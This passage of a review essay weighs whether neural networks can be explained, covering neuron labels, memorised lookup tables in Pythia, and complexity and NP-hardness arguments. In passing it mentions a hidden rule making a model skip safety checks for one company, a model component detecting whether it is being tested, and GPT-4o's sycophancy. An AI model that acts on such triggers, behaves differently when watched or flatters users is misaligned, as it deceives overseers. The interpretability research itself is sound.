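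The mistake in 2020 was to conclude that there was no common thread because researchers saw none. If they had only listed the neuron as unexplained, they would have had nothing to retract. The theory of superposition made the error worse because it predicts arbitrary mixtures, which makes it seem pointless to re-examine any particular one.

But we can't infer from one reversal how many others to expect. Neurons that finally make sense get more attention than those that still don't. Finding a label for a neuron also has little bearing on other unexplained parts, such as the nonlinear error of an autoencoder or the structureless errors that undermine compact proofs.

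The V shape could itself be an invention. People are good at finding something in common between any two things. If a neuron responded to umbrellas, bats and accordions, we could call it a detector of folding things, and we might be right, or we might just be clever. To find out, researchers need to fix the label first and then test it on inputs that separate it from its rivals. For neuron 4e:55, someone who has never seen its responses could collect two sets of images:

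| Images | If it detects V shapes | If it mixes cats and cars |
|---|---|---|
| V shapes without a cat or car | Strong response | Little response |
| Cats and cars from angles that show no V | Little response | Strong response |

A strong response to both sets would suggest that neither label is adequate. The pool table and the bullet train belong in the first row, but they are much weaker evidence if Cammarata picked them from images he already knew would activate the neuron.

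Tigges and colleagues tested their descriptions by prediction. Given a neuron's description, an AI judge could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy. One of their neurons responds to Colorado, and even the label "American places" would do well on it, since most random passages mention no such place. Distinguishing passages about Colorado from passages about Utah would be harder. In a more demanding test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from silencing the neuron. They could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion fragments. This shows that a label describes something the neuron responds to, but it can't rule out a second meaning, because text about the first is enough to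 pass. The Colorado neuron, for instance, also responds to tornadoes in rare cases.

*Curve Detectors*, an earlier study of InceptionV1, looked for second meanings more directly. It classified images that activated the curve neurons at strengths from weak to strong, and concluded that any secondary function would have to be rare. Labels should also be accurate on text from a new source, since earlier work cited by Shone and Dunlap found that explanations of neurons change with the dataset. Some labels have been useful on a new task. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons partly by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. These neurons generally detected it better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

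A blind test also needs fake neurons. Researchers could pool the texts that activate two unrelated neurons, present them as the record of one, and mix these fakes in with real cases. Suppose the labellers find one main meaning in 90% of the real neurons and in 60% of the fakes. If they never miss a true single meaning, and accept true mixtures as often as they accept fakes, then the real share p satisfies

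0.9 = p + 0.6 × (1 − p)

which gives 75%. If they accept 85% of the fakes, the same calculation gives only 33%.

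## Are there components with nothing in them to explain?

Some components may have no hidden meaning for a label to capture, because they only store facts that follow no rule. Similarly, nobody can learn from a telephone directory why one person's number ends in 7 and the next person's ends in 2.

The argument for leaving such components alone has two premises. The first is that explaining something means finding a description shorter than the thing itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold a version of this view. A pendulum's positions over an hour would fill a long table, but an equation and a starting position reproduce all of them. Observations with no regularities can't be compressed, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi call them incomprehensible. The second premise is that arbitrary facts have no shorter description. So once researchers have shown that a component is a table of arbitrary facts, they don't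 need to find a further mechanism.

Suppose we assign 1,000 people at random to baseball, basketball and American football. There are 3¹⁰⁰⁰ possible assignments, and to pick out one of them takes

log₂(3¹⁰⁰⁰) = 1,000 × log₂ 3 ≈ 1,585 bits

whether we store it on paper or in a network's weights. A clever code could shorten a few assignments, but there are too few short descriptions to go round. Fewer than one assignment in 500,000 has a description that saves even 20 bits.

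An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. An object is incompressible if no such program is appreciably shorter than the object itself. Almost all random assignments are incompressible.

### Fifty thousand neurons and three sports

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Neel Nanda, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, János Kramár and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind tried to work out how a real language model stores a table like this. Their model, Pythia 2.8B, completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". They studied how it does this for about 1,500 athletes from the same three sports.

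A stripped-down version of the model keeps only what the task needs. Its attention heads add the representation of an athlete's first name to that of the surname. Five MLP layers (layers of ordinary neurons, as opposed to attention heads) then turn the result into something from which a weighted sum recovers the athlete's sport. These layers contain about 50,000 neurons, and the stripped-down model was right for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

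The layers can't just add up evidence from the two names. If they did, the basketball scores would satisfy

score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball. Suppose a model scored each full name for basketball by adding one number for the first name and another for the last name. If Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both scored highly, then Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan would too, whether or not anyone with that name played basketball. To avoid this error, something in the model's layers has to respond to the combination of first and last name.

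The team's simplest hypothesis was that single neurons do this. A neuron that computes (M + J − 1)⁺, where M is 1 for the first name Michael and J is 1 for the surname Jordan, is active only when both are present. It could then supply every fact the model has stored about Michael Jordan. If so, the layers should work independently of one another, but the model got noticeably worse when the team replaced what one layer passed to another with an average. The same neurons should also matter for every fact about a person, but across nine facts about Jordan the team found almost no overlap, except between two facts whose answers were both years. Finally, the neurons that feed directly into the answer should detect the combination themselves. In a typical one, only about 23% of the combination's effect arose in the neuron itself, and the rest came from earlier layers.

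The second hypothesis was that the early layers hash each name, scrambling it into a code unlike the codes of similar names, and that later layers look up the code. If the hashing took no account of the facts, nobody could read the sport from the early layers, and these layers would respond the same way to famous and unknown names. Instead, the sport became gradually easier to read across the layers, and famous names produced larger outputs. A weaker version, in which the hashing is imperfect, fits the evidence, but the team found it extremely hard to think of a result that would refute it.

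A neuron in layer 5 has some visible structure. Given one baseball player and one other athlete, it is more active for the baseball player about 89% of the time. It also responds to the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External links".

After six or seven months of full-time work, the Google DeepMind team gave up and recommended treating the lookup as a single unit. The team distinguished features that many examples share, such as "first name is George", from features of one example, such as "is LeBron James". If a shared feature predicted the sport, the model could use it on athletes it had never seen and would have less to memorise. In a pure memorisation task, no shared feature predicts the answer, so the intermediate steps can only be mixtures of individual cases. A neuron that outputs 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge and so on is itself a small lookup table. Describing the five layers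 as a sum of thousands of these tables is exact, but it only restates the full table in pieces.

The team also had a practical reason for advising others to study how the model represents a fact once it has looked it up. The early layers make little use of the text before the name, so they can't be doing much here except supplying facts, and later layers use only the result. The team suspected that the lookup itself might be impossible to interpret, but said they were far from ruling out an interpretation.

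The sizes involved support part of this conclusion. The sports of 1,500 athletes take at most about 2,400 bits. The 50,000 neurons have about 256 million weights, since each has 2,560 incoming and 2,560 outgoing. The written-out table is therefore a huge compression of what the layers do with these names and, by the first premise, a good explanation. But it has only behavioural faithfulness, since it doesn't describe the steps. The team also acknowledged that 1,500 facts are too few to determine what so many neurons do. The same layers presumably store facts about cities and chemical elements, and a study of athletes might not reveal a method common to all of these.

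### How arbitrary are facts?

A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have memorised the fact, or it may have inferred it from the Swedish-sounding name. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, checked 1,209 facts that earlier researchers had assumed GPT-2 XL was recalling from memory. They judged that 510 answers probably relied on clues like this, and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised. When they ran a standard test of which components matter on each kind of answer separately, middle layers mattered most for real recall, and late layers were critical for clues and guesses. A researcher who tested all the answers together could easily mistake a component that makes inferences for one that stores facts.

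Clues also make the table shorter. Suppose we could guess the right sport from a person's name 80% of the time, with the errors split evenly between the other two sports. An entry would then take 0.92 bits on average instead of 1.58, so the table for 1,000 people would shrink from 1,585 bits to about 922, plus the length of the rules for guessing. Those rules are a mechanism, and the lookup-table argument is no reason to leave them unexplained.

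Google DeepMind calls such tasks "memorisation with rules of thumb". Most English nouns, for example, form the plural by adding an "s", but "children" has to be memorised. The team thought the athlete task was closer to pure memorisation, because guesses based on clues in the names were far less accurate than the model. That seems right, but it means the second premise is true only of what is left after the best available guess.

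### A long table with a short method

Even if the numbers in a telephone directory are arbitrary, "sorted by surname" is a short and complete explanation of how to find one. The lookup-table argument doesn't account for this difference between a table's contents and the method of retrieving them.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, wrote down a formula for an MLP that stores any list of facts:

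output = v₁K(k₁, z) + v₂K(k₂, z) + v₃K(k₃, z) + …

Here z is the question, each k represents a name, each v is that name's answer, and K measures how similar the question is to the name. In the simplest version, K is roughly the square of the ordinary similarity. Suppose a name has an ordinary similarity of 1 to itself and 0.2 to every other name. A question about it then retrieves that name's answer at a strength of 1 and each other answer at 0.04. But if thirty of the other names share the same wrong answer, that answer has a total strength of 1.2, which is more than the correct answer has.

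We can make predictions from this formula that we couldn't make from the list of facts. Names with similar representations should interfere with each other. Inside a transformer, attention delivers a slightly blurred version of the name, so facts whose answer has only a narrow lead over the alternatives should fail first. In experiments with one-layer transformers, Garcia and colleagues found that an MLP that stored every fact correctly on its own could still be unreliable until those leads were large enough.

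The number of weights the formula needs grows at the slowest rate information theory allows, though networks trained in the usual way still needed six to ten times fewer. Garcia and colleagues also prove that any MLP can be rewritten in this form, given enough varied examples, but K may then be as complicated as the original weights, which limits the result's usefulness. They leave pretrained language models to future work, so the five layers in Pythia remain unexplained. Still, it can be possible to explain briefly how a table works even when there is no short explanation of its contents.

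Researchers can also be wrong about which component holds the lookup table. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained small models on random facts about made-up people. Each person's representation came to contain the sum of that person's attributes, and the MLP only picked out the one needed to answer the question. The researchers then froze the MLP and gave the people representations that encoded new facts. The MLP produced the correct new answers without retraining, whereas a lookup table would have kept returning the old ones. The facts still took up about as much space, but they were in the representations. Anyone who had dismissed the MLP as a lookup table would have stopped studying the only component with a general mechanism.

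Where facts are stored also varies between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that GPT-style models store facts mainly in early MLP layers, while Qwen-based models rely more on attention.

In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) report a stranger result, about deliberately arbitrary facts. They had a model memorise a map in which many long, separate paths lead out from one central point. The model was trained on every individual link but on complete routes to only some of the endpoints, yet it produced correct routes to the others. Its internal representations reflected distances on the map, even between points that had never appeared together in training. With a plain table of links, it would have had to chain many lookups together, which is very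 hard to learn without help at each step.

No rule generates the links, and this arrangement takes up at least as much space as a table would. But it gives the model an ability that you can't see in the list of links. Noroozizadeh and colleagues say the arrangement may also make individual facts harder to edit or remove, because they depend on one another. So far the evidence for this kind of reasoning comes from artificial tasks.

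### Models with real tables

Engineers have built lookup tables into some language models. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes one such design from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The last few fragments of text determine which rows of the table the model fetches, and a number between 0 and 1, called a gate, scales what those rows contribute. With the table switched off, a model kept 29 to 44% of its performance on tests of factual knowledge, but 81 to 93% on reading comprehension.

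This component is known to be a table, but its effects still need explaining. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the version in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, where emptying the table lowers the model's score on questions about obscure people and things from 52.4 points to 15.6. They found that one row for the words "a good" had 57 times as much weight (measured by the squares of the gates) in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason". The row is identical in both cases, so the difference comes from the gate, which depends on how the rest of the network has processed the sentence. Knowing the table's full contents would therefore not be enough to predict the difference.

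### Where the entries came from

An entry in a table can be explained by where it came from, even if it fits no pattern. If a model said that Michael Jordan plays baseball, we could learn from the weights only that baseball got the highest score. The explanation might be in the training data, which could include reports of his 1994 season in minor-league baseball. Google DeepMind suggests looking for such explanations with influence functions, which estimate how an output would change if a particular training example had counted for more or less. The team expects to learn little this way when a network has learned only a list of facts, because it is already known which example produced each entry. The method could be more informative for language models, which pick up facts while learning to predict text.

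Whether something can be compressed also depends on what information one already has. Someone with no other information needs 1,585 bits to describe our 1,000 random assignments, while someone who has the original register needs only the instruction to copy the third column. Similarly, a model's table of facts might have a short description for a person who has the training text, perhaps "what most of the documents say, for subjects that come up often enough". In Søgaard's terms, such a table would be inference-opaque but not training-opaque. From that description we can learn why an entry is wrong and which others may be wrong for the same reason, but not how the network retrieves an entry.

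### Networks trained on random labels

Networks that had nothing else to learn should contain the purest lookup tables. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) describes networks trained on photographs whose labels had been replaced with random ones. The networks learned these labels perfectly, with no change to the training settings. With 50,000 photographs and ten possible labels, the random labels contain about 166,000 bits of information that follow no rule.

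Even networks trained on random labels learned something general. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) found that the networks' weights lined up with the main patterns of variation in the images, so the weights reflected the photographs as well as the arbitrary labels. When the networks were then trained on new images, they learned faster than networks that started from scratch.

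It isn't clear that the memorised part forms a component. According to *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024), one group found that networks memorise mislabelled images in their late layers, while another traced the memorisation to small sets of neurons scattered throughout the network. Memorisation can also be hard to interpret in small networks. *Fact Finding* reports that tiny networks trained to give random labels to pairs of whole numbers were no easier to interpret than Pythia.

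### What would show that a component is a mere table?

Failing to find structure is weak evidence that there is none. If an official assigned a million people to the three sports using the base-3 digits of π, the result would, as far as anyone knows, pass every ordinary test of randomness, though a program of a few lines could reproduce it. An analyst who didn't think of π would report that the table couldn't be compressed below 1.6 million bits.

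Nor can mathematics settle the matter in general, as Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s. Suppose we could prove that some particular object needs a program of at least a million bits. We could then write a short program that goes through all possible proofs in order, stops at the first one that establishes this about any object, and prints that object. The search program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the proof must have been wrong. Any consistent set of axioms therefore has a limit above which it can't prove that a given object is incompressible. (Proving that something *is* compressible is easy, since one only has to produce the short program.)

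We have the best grounds for calling a table arbitrary when we know how it was made. If we rolled dice for the labels, the counting argument makes a hidden rule extremely unlikely, and we don't need a proof. We don't have that assurance about real facts, so researchers have to test whether they follow rules. They can train a separate predictor on half of the entries, giving it everything that the component receives, and see whether it does better on the other half than guessing from how common each answer is. If it does, the table has rules in it. If it doesn't, that is some evidence that the table is arbitrary, though a better predictor might still succeed.

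A team has to show more than that the entries are arbitrary. It should say which inputs the table covers and what the component does with others, since the network will produce some answer for Tim Jordan. It should check that the entries are in this component by changing the representations that feed it, as Ravfogel and colleagues did. It should also test whether changing one entry changes others, and ask questions that combine several entries, because a geometry like the one in the map experiment would show up there. It also has to explain retrieval, including when the rest of the network uses the answer and when it doesn't. *Fact Finding* meets some of these requirements for its athletes, and it presents the black box only as a working recommendation.

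A newer method looks for memorised material directly in the weights. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* builds on the observation that changing weights used for general skills raises the loss on many examples, while changing weights that store one memorised item affects very few. This could help a team find tables of memorised items. But Goodfire notes that the weights affecting few examples also include those for other patterns the model rarely uses. A rule that made a model skip its safety checks whenever a request mentioned a particular company would rarely apply, so it could look just like a memorised fact.

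## Do complexity and computational hardness put explanation out of reach?

The lookup-table argument justifies leaving a component unexplained only if its contents follow no rule. Other arguments apply to whole networks, either because a large model is too complex to explain or because finding the explanation would take more computation than anyone will ever have. If one of these arguments is right, researchers could justifiably leave most of a network unexplained without studying it piece by piece.

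### Networks as complex systems

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-author Laura Hiscott begin their argument from complexity with the premise that neural networks are complex systems, like the weather or a living body. Such a system has an enormous number of parts with many weak connections between them, and it does things that a smaller collection of the same parts could not. Few people would deny that large language models fit this description.

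The next premise is that starting from the smallest parts is the wrong way to understand a complex system. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule of air, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers, which suggests that the parts matter less than how they are organised.

Biology doesn't fit this premise very well. Stanford researcher Chris Potts replies in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that AI researchers should be as ambitious as biologists, who study systems that look harder to understand than networks we built ourselves. Biologists worked out how cells put amino acids in the right order. They explained the process in terms of its parts, without going down to subatomic particles.

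Physicists have short explanations of systems with far more parts than any network. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and squeezing it into half a litre at the same temperature doubles its pressure. Pressure comes from molecules hitting the walls, and in half the space they hit each patch of wall twice as often. Hendrycks and Hiscott could accept this example, because they object to only one route to explanation and also want to study networks at a higher level. They favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, and strengthens or weakens them.

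But a network may not behave much like a gas. Ecologists quoted in Peter Park's *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022) say the gas law works because it averages over a vast number of separate interactions, whereas local interactions in an ecosystem matter too much to average away. If one unusual neuron determines how a model handles reports of fraud, an average over all its neurons won't reveal that.

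Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the size of the models. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph at a time, which is less than a kilobyte. An explanation that a person could grasp would therefore have to be about a billion times shorter than the model. If that were possible, they suggest, we could probably have used a much simpler model. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

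File size is a poor measure of complexity, since a few lines of code can generate a terabyte of random-looking weights. Still, a trained model contains a lot of information, and an explanation of *everything* it does would probably have to be complex too. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) cites a theorem that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must fail on some inputs. Those could be most inputs or one in a trillion. And researchers rarely want to explain everything at once. The account of how GPT-2 chooses "Mary" over "John" isn't worse for leaving out nearly everything else GPT-2 can do.

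Hendrycks and Hiscott have a stronger argument when they say that short explanations leave out edge cases, where much of the danger lies. Explaining a model's usual behaviour isn't enough to show that it is safe. But edge cases can be explained separately. When CLIP misclassified an apple because of a paper label, for example, researchers explained the error by looking inside the network.

### The record so far

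Hendrycks and Hiscott think experience supports their view. They list five lines of research that caused excitement and then disappointed, and describe the returns as "roughly nonexistent". Their article dates from May 2025, and later results have changed the assessment of some of the five.

One of them is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most. In one test, the maps barely changed when researchers randomised some of the network's layers. That is a real failure, but saliency maps were never an attempt at reverse-engineering. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, puts them and mechanistic methods under separate headings.

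One objection to feature visualisation, which produces images that strongly activate a neuron, was that neurons respond to unrelated things. That objection is weaker now that Cammarata has found a V shape in both the cats and the cars that activate one neuron, and Goodfire has reported that most neurons in one large model do mainly one job.

In the third case, a neuron in BERT, an early language model, seemed to have a clear meaning on one set of sentences, but the pattern disappeared on another. Researchers still have this problem. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a study in which a standard method found markedly different circuits for the same behaviour when given paraphrased prompts.

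In the fourth case, a Google DeepMind team spent months on one task in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and found components that did less well when the question's format changed slightly. Anthropic has since applied attribution graphs to a commercial model, but they gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of prompts. Barez and colleagues report that training the cross-layer transcoders used to build these graphs can take thousands of GPU-hours for a 9-billion-parameter model, and they call the largest models intractable for now.

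Besides doing worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests, sparse autoencoders can reproduce a model's activations inaccurately. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) calculated a guaranteed upper bound on this error for autoencoders and transcoders in each layer of GPT-2, covering any activations in a region around those of a given sentence. This bound was substantial in every layer and tended to grow in later ones. When they retrained one layer's autoencoder to keep the worst-case error small, the bound fell by about 90%, and the autoencoder used 81% fewer features at a time. Much of the error in that layer therefore came from how the autoencoder had been trained rather than from complexity. But GPT-2 is small by current standards, and their method can't yet verify a whole model.

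Even a careful explanation of a small network may not last. Barez and colleagues describe networks trained on group operations, such as shuffles of a pack of cards, where two shuffles in a row always amount to some single shuffle. In 2023 one team explained how such networks find the single operation. In 2024 another team argued that this account was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete and gave a broader account. Hendrycks and Hiscott could cite this as another finding that failed to last, but it also looks like ordinary scientific progress, since the third account covered the earlier two.

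Potts rejects the claim that interpretability has produced nothing useful, and gives examples of better models that came out of it. The discovery of induction heads, components that continue repeated patterns in a text, led to improvements in another kind of language model. But he admits he has no comparable success in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find the cause or fix it.

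The top-down alternative also has weaknesses. According to Barez and colleagues, steering vectors, which push a model's activations in a chosen direction, often work less well on related tasks than on the tasks they were derived from. For example, a vector that reduces toxic language on a standard test may fail on new slang.

The record therefore supports the conclusion that current methods explain little of a large model and that many early claims were too confident. Neither this record nor the month of failed work on the puzzling neuron establishes whether the rest is beyond explanation.

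### Processes without a shortcut

An astronomer can calculate where the Earth will be in a thousand years without working through every day in between. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram argues that many processes allow no such shortcut, and that finding out what they do requires carrying out all the steps or an equal amount of other work. He calls this computational irreducibility.

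His standard examples are cellular automata, which are rows of cells with a rule for producing each row from the one before. In Rule 30, every cell is 0 or 1. A cell becomes 1 if exactly one of two things is true: its left neighbour was 1, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was 1. Starting from a single 1, the first six rows are

```
     1
    111
   11001
  1101111
 110010001
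11011110111
```

The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 and continues without any obvious pattern. Wolfram conjectures that finding its value in a distant row requires about as much work as running the automaton, which means computing a trillion cells for the first million rows.

By contrast, we can predict the fourth cell from the left. From the third row on, it goes 0, 1, 0, 1, and we can show that it always will. Each row starts one place further left than the last, so the rule computes the fourth cell from the second, third and fourth cells of the previous row. From the third row on, the second cell is always 1 and the third is always 0, so the rule makes the fourth cell the opposite of the fourth cell in the previous row. We therefore know that it is 1 in the millionth row, and why, without calculating a trillion cells.

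Rule 30 therefore contains a part that we can explain completely, even if Wolfram is right about the middle column. Irreducibility rules out a general shortcut to every cell, but some parts can still have useful explanations. The example also weakens Potts's reply. He stresses that networks are deterministic systems that we made, but Rule 30 is also such a system.

Wolfram applied the idea to machine learning in 2024. He thinks training resembles evolution because both find things that work, whether or not anyone can understand them. In his view, if we insisted on understandable systems, we would lose access to irreducible processes, and probably to much of what makes these models successful. He claims that trained networks rely on irreducible processes, which is plausible for some of their behaviour, though nobody has shown it for all of it. He also claims that we can't expect a human-level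 explanation of such a process, but the fourth cell shows that we can sometimes explain a part even if we can't explain the whole.

Irreducibility hardly matters for a single answer, because running a model once takes little compute. It becomes a problem when the model acts in the world. Park compares AI agents to organisms in an ecosystem, where it is hard to predict which features of the surroundings will matter, the interactions are complicated, and the organisms themselves change the situation. Park concludes that running a complex agent in the exact environment is generally the most efficient way to learn what it will do there, and that data from inside the agent offer no shortcut.

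Park cites the Human Brain Project as a warning. It was a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain from the bottom up, and he thinks it failed because brains are irreducible. Beren, a commenter with a background in neuroscience, thinks bad management and inflated goals are just as likely to be the reason, and adds that researchers have much better access to a network than to a brain. Park replies that better access doesn't remove irreducibility. This is true, but better access does make it much easier to find whatever is reducible.

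Park concedes that simplified models can make reliable predictions about irreducible systems, provided they predict only a few things. He mentions the biologist Ronald Fisher's explanation of why most species have about as many males as females. If males are scarce, the average male has more offspring than the average female, so parents who tend to have sons end up with more grandchildren, and the shortage disappears. Fisher's argument predicts almost nothing else an animal does. The ecologists Park quotes go further and say that people can often explain a complex ecosystem's behaviour in hindsight, even when they could not have predicted it.

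Park's critics think safety researchers mostly need limited predictions like Fisher's. Erik, another commenter, points out that anyone who knows roughly how the chess program AlphaZero works can predict that it will win, even though nobody can predict each of its moves without running it. Similarly, a researcher might find a part of a model that checks whether the model is still being tested, and learn something important without predicting any particular action. Another critic, Beth, notes that we predict people quite well from their goals and habits.

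Park agreed with Beth, and said his real concern was whether predictions based on a model's internal data would hold in unfamiliar settings. That concern is fair, but it is a much weaker claim than saying no shortcut exists. Most sciences rely on simplified models, and as another commenter observed, these carry over to new conditions well in chemistry but badly in ecology. We have to find out by experiment which of the two interpretability will resemble, because calling a network "irreducible" doesn't settle the question.

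### Circuits that are hard to find

Unlike Wolfram and Park, who rely on analogies, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove theorems in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They study networks made only of layers of ordinary neurons, and treat any subset of the neurons as a possible circuit. A circuit is *sufficient* for an input if it gives the same output as the whole network when all the other neurons are silent. The whole network is always sufficient, so the interesting question is whether a small circuit is too.

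Trying every subset is hopeless, because a network with 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ of them. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a small sufficient circuit is NP-complete. In other words, it is quick to check a proposed answer, but no method can find one quickly for every network unless P = NP, which most experts doubt. "Quickly" here means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. They classified many related questions as well:

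| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Can a circuit of at most *u* neurons reproduce the output for one given input? | NP-complete |
| Can a circuit of at most *u* neurons do so for every possible input? | Probably harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Can silencing at most *u* neurons change the output for a given input? | NP-complete |
| Do at most *k* neurons include a member of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard |
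| Which neurons respond to everything in one set of inputs and nothing in another? | Easy |
| Which circuit reproduces the output for a given input and includes at least one neuron that it can't do without? | Easy |

Settling for an approximate answer doesn't help with the hard searches. For example, no fast method is guaranteed to find a sufficient circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. Keeping the network shallow doesn't help either.

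The last question in the table is easy because a binary search can answer it. Suppose we silence 1,024 neurons one after another, in any order, and the output is right at the start and wrong at the end. At some point, silencing one more neuron must break it. To find that point, we first silence 512 neurons. If the output is still right, we try the first 768, and if it is wrong, the first 256. Ten such tests find a neuron whose loss breaks the circuit that remains. Adolfi and colleagues call this circuit quasi-minimal, because only one of its neurons has to matter and hundreds of the others may be useless. They suspect that popular automated methods mostly find circuits like this, which would help to explain why some circuits look right at first and then fail on new inputs.

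A search that tests components one at a time can mistake a circuit for the smallest one that works. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. One component outputs x₂, two others each output x₁, and the last step returns 1 if an odd number of components output 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the answer is always x₂. Removing any one of the three components breaks the circuit. But removing both copies of x₁ together leaves the answer unchanged, so the search misses a smaller circuit that works.

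### The worst case and the usual case

NP-completeness describes how hard a problem is in its worst cases. Mathematicians typically prove it by encoding a problem already known to be NP-complete as a case of the new one, here as a network with specially chosen weights. People don't train networks to encode such problems, so the theorem doesn't establish whether networks trained on text or photographs are hard to analyse, easy, or a mix of both.

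Engineers solve NP-complete problems every day, including scheduling problems and large logical puzzles, because the cases they meet tend to have structure that software can exploit. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers can translate the NP-complete questions about circuits into logical puzzles and use the same software. One method Hadad and colleagues use to search for the smallest circuit includes an NP-complete step, which existing solvers can often handle in practice.

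Hadad and colleagues also found that proving a circuit reliable takes far longer than testing it on samples. On a small network that reads handwritten digits, an ordinary search that tested circuits on sample images took about 0.3 seconds, but only 19% of its circuits stayed close to the full network under every small change to the images. A search that proved this property for each circuit succeeded every time and found circuits only slightly larger (16 neurons on average instead of 13), but it took about ten minutes. On the other three image tasks, the search with proofs took between 9,000 and 18,000 times as long as sampling. The researchers accept that such proofs are not yet feasible for the most advanced models.

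Adolfi and colleagues are less hopeful about the usual case. They think worst-case analysis is the right place to start while we know so little about trained networks, and they read the mixed results of existing methods as evidence that real networks have no convenient structure. The retrained autoencoder is a reason to be cautious about that inference, since a method can also give poor results because people trained it for the wrong thing. Adolfi and colleagues still say that their theorems "should not paralyze" interpretability, and they recommend looking for questions that are useful and easy.

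Small changes in a question can greatly affect how hard it is to answer. A circuit that works for every input is harder to find than one that works for a single input. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, asked instead which parts of the input are enough to fix a network's answer, and found that a set that works for every input is easier to find than one that works for a single input. A single input can have exponentially many minimal sets of this kind, but only one minimal set works for all inputs.

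These theorems are about finding circuits, and a circuit is only the start of an explanation. Researchers who had the smallest circuit would still have to work out what its neurons do, and they might understand a larger circuit well without finding the smallest one.

### Gödel, rules and an infinite regress

Cheng claims more than any of these authors, namely that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly the ones that nobody can explain. The argument runs as follows:

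1. Suppose that someone has fully explained a language model.
2. Then a set of rules that people can read describes its behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system, a program that applies "if this, then that" rules written by people.
4. Expert systems are weaker than language models, as decades of experience have shown.
5. So the rules can't describe everything the model does, which contradicts step 2.

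Step 2 assumes a lot, since most explanations in interpretability research are not lists of if-then rules and don't cover every input. But the main mistake is that "expert system" changes meaning between steps 3 and 4. In step 3 it means any readable set of rules that could exist, while in step 4 it means the programs that engineers wrote in the 1980s by interviewing experts. Those programs were weak because experts couldn't put most of their skill into words, which is weak evidence about what researchers could read off a trained network. A network's own arithmetic is a finite set of exact rules that has all of the network's abilities. If those rules count as readable, step 4 is false, and if they don't, Cheng needs an argument that doesn't rely on the history of expert systems to show that no readable version exists.

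The conclusion would not follow even if the five steps were sound. They would show that the rules fail to capture some of a model's behaviour, but not that the rules fail to capture all of the valuable behaviour.

Cheng then says that Gödel's incompleteness theorem is an obstacle to a model explaining itself, because a sufficiently complex formal system can't fully describe itself from within. Gödel actually proved that any consistent system of axioms that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer could list, leaves some statement about numbers that it can neither prove nor refute. Such systems can describe themselves in great detail, and Gödel's proof depends on this. A program can also print its own complete code. And a language model is not a set of axioms, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

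Related theorems show that no procedure can answer every question about what an arbitrary program will eventually do. But a network does a fixed amount of arithmetic to produce one fragment of text, and its input has a maximum length, so in principle we could answer questions about its outputs by trying every input. In practice there are too many to try, since a vocabulary of 50,000 fragments allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts that are only ten fragments long. Adolfi and colleagues study this kind of obstacle, and it is logically possible to find a way round it.

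Cheng asks who would explain the larger system if a larger system explained the model. This regress would be fatal if we had to understand an explainer before we could use its explanation, but often we only have to check the explanation. Suppose an AI system that nobody understands proposes a circuit of 20 neurons for one input. We can silence the other neurons and run the network once to see whether the output is the same. NP-complete problems also allow quick checks, even though their answers are hard to find. The regress is a more serious problem when someone claims that a circuit works for *every* input, because checking that is also hard, and we might have to trust the system.

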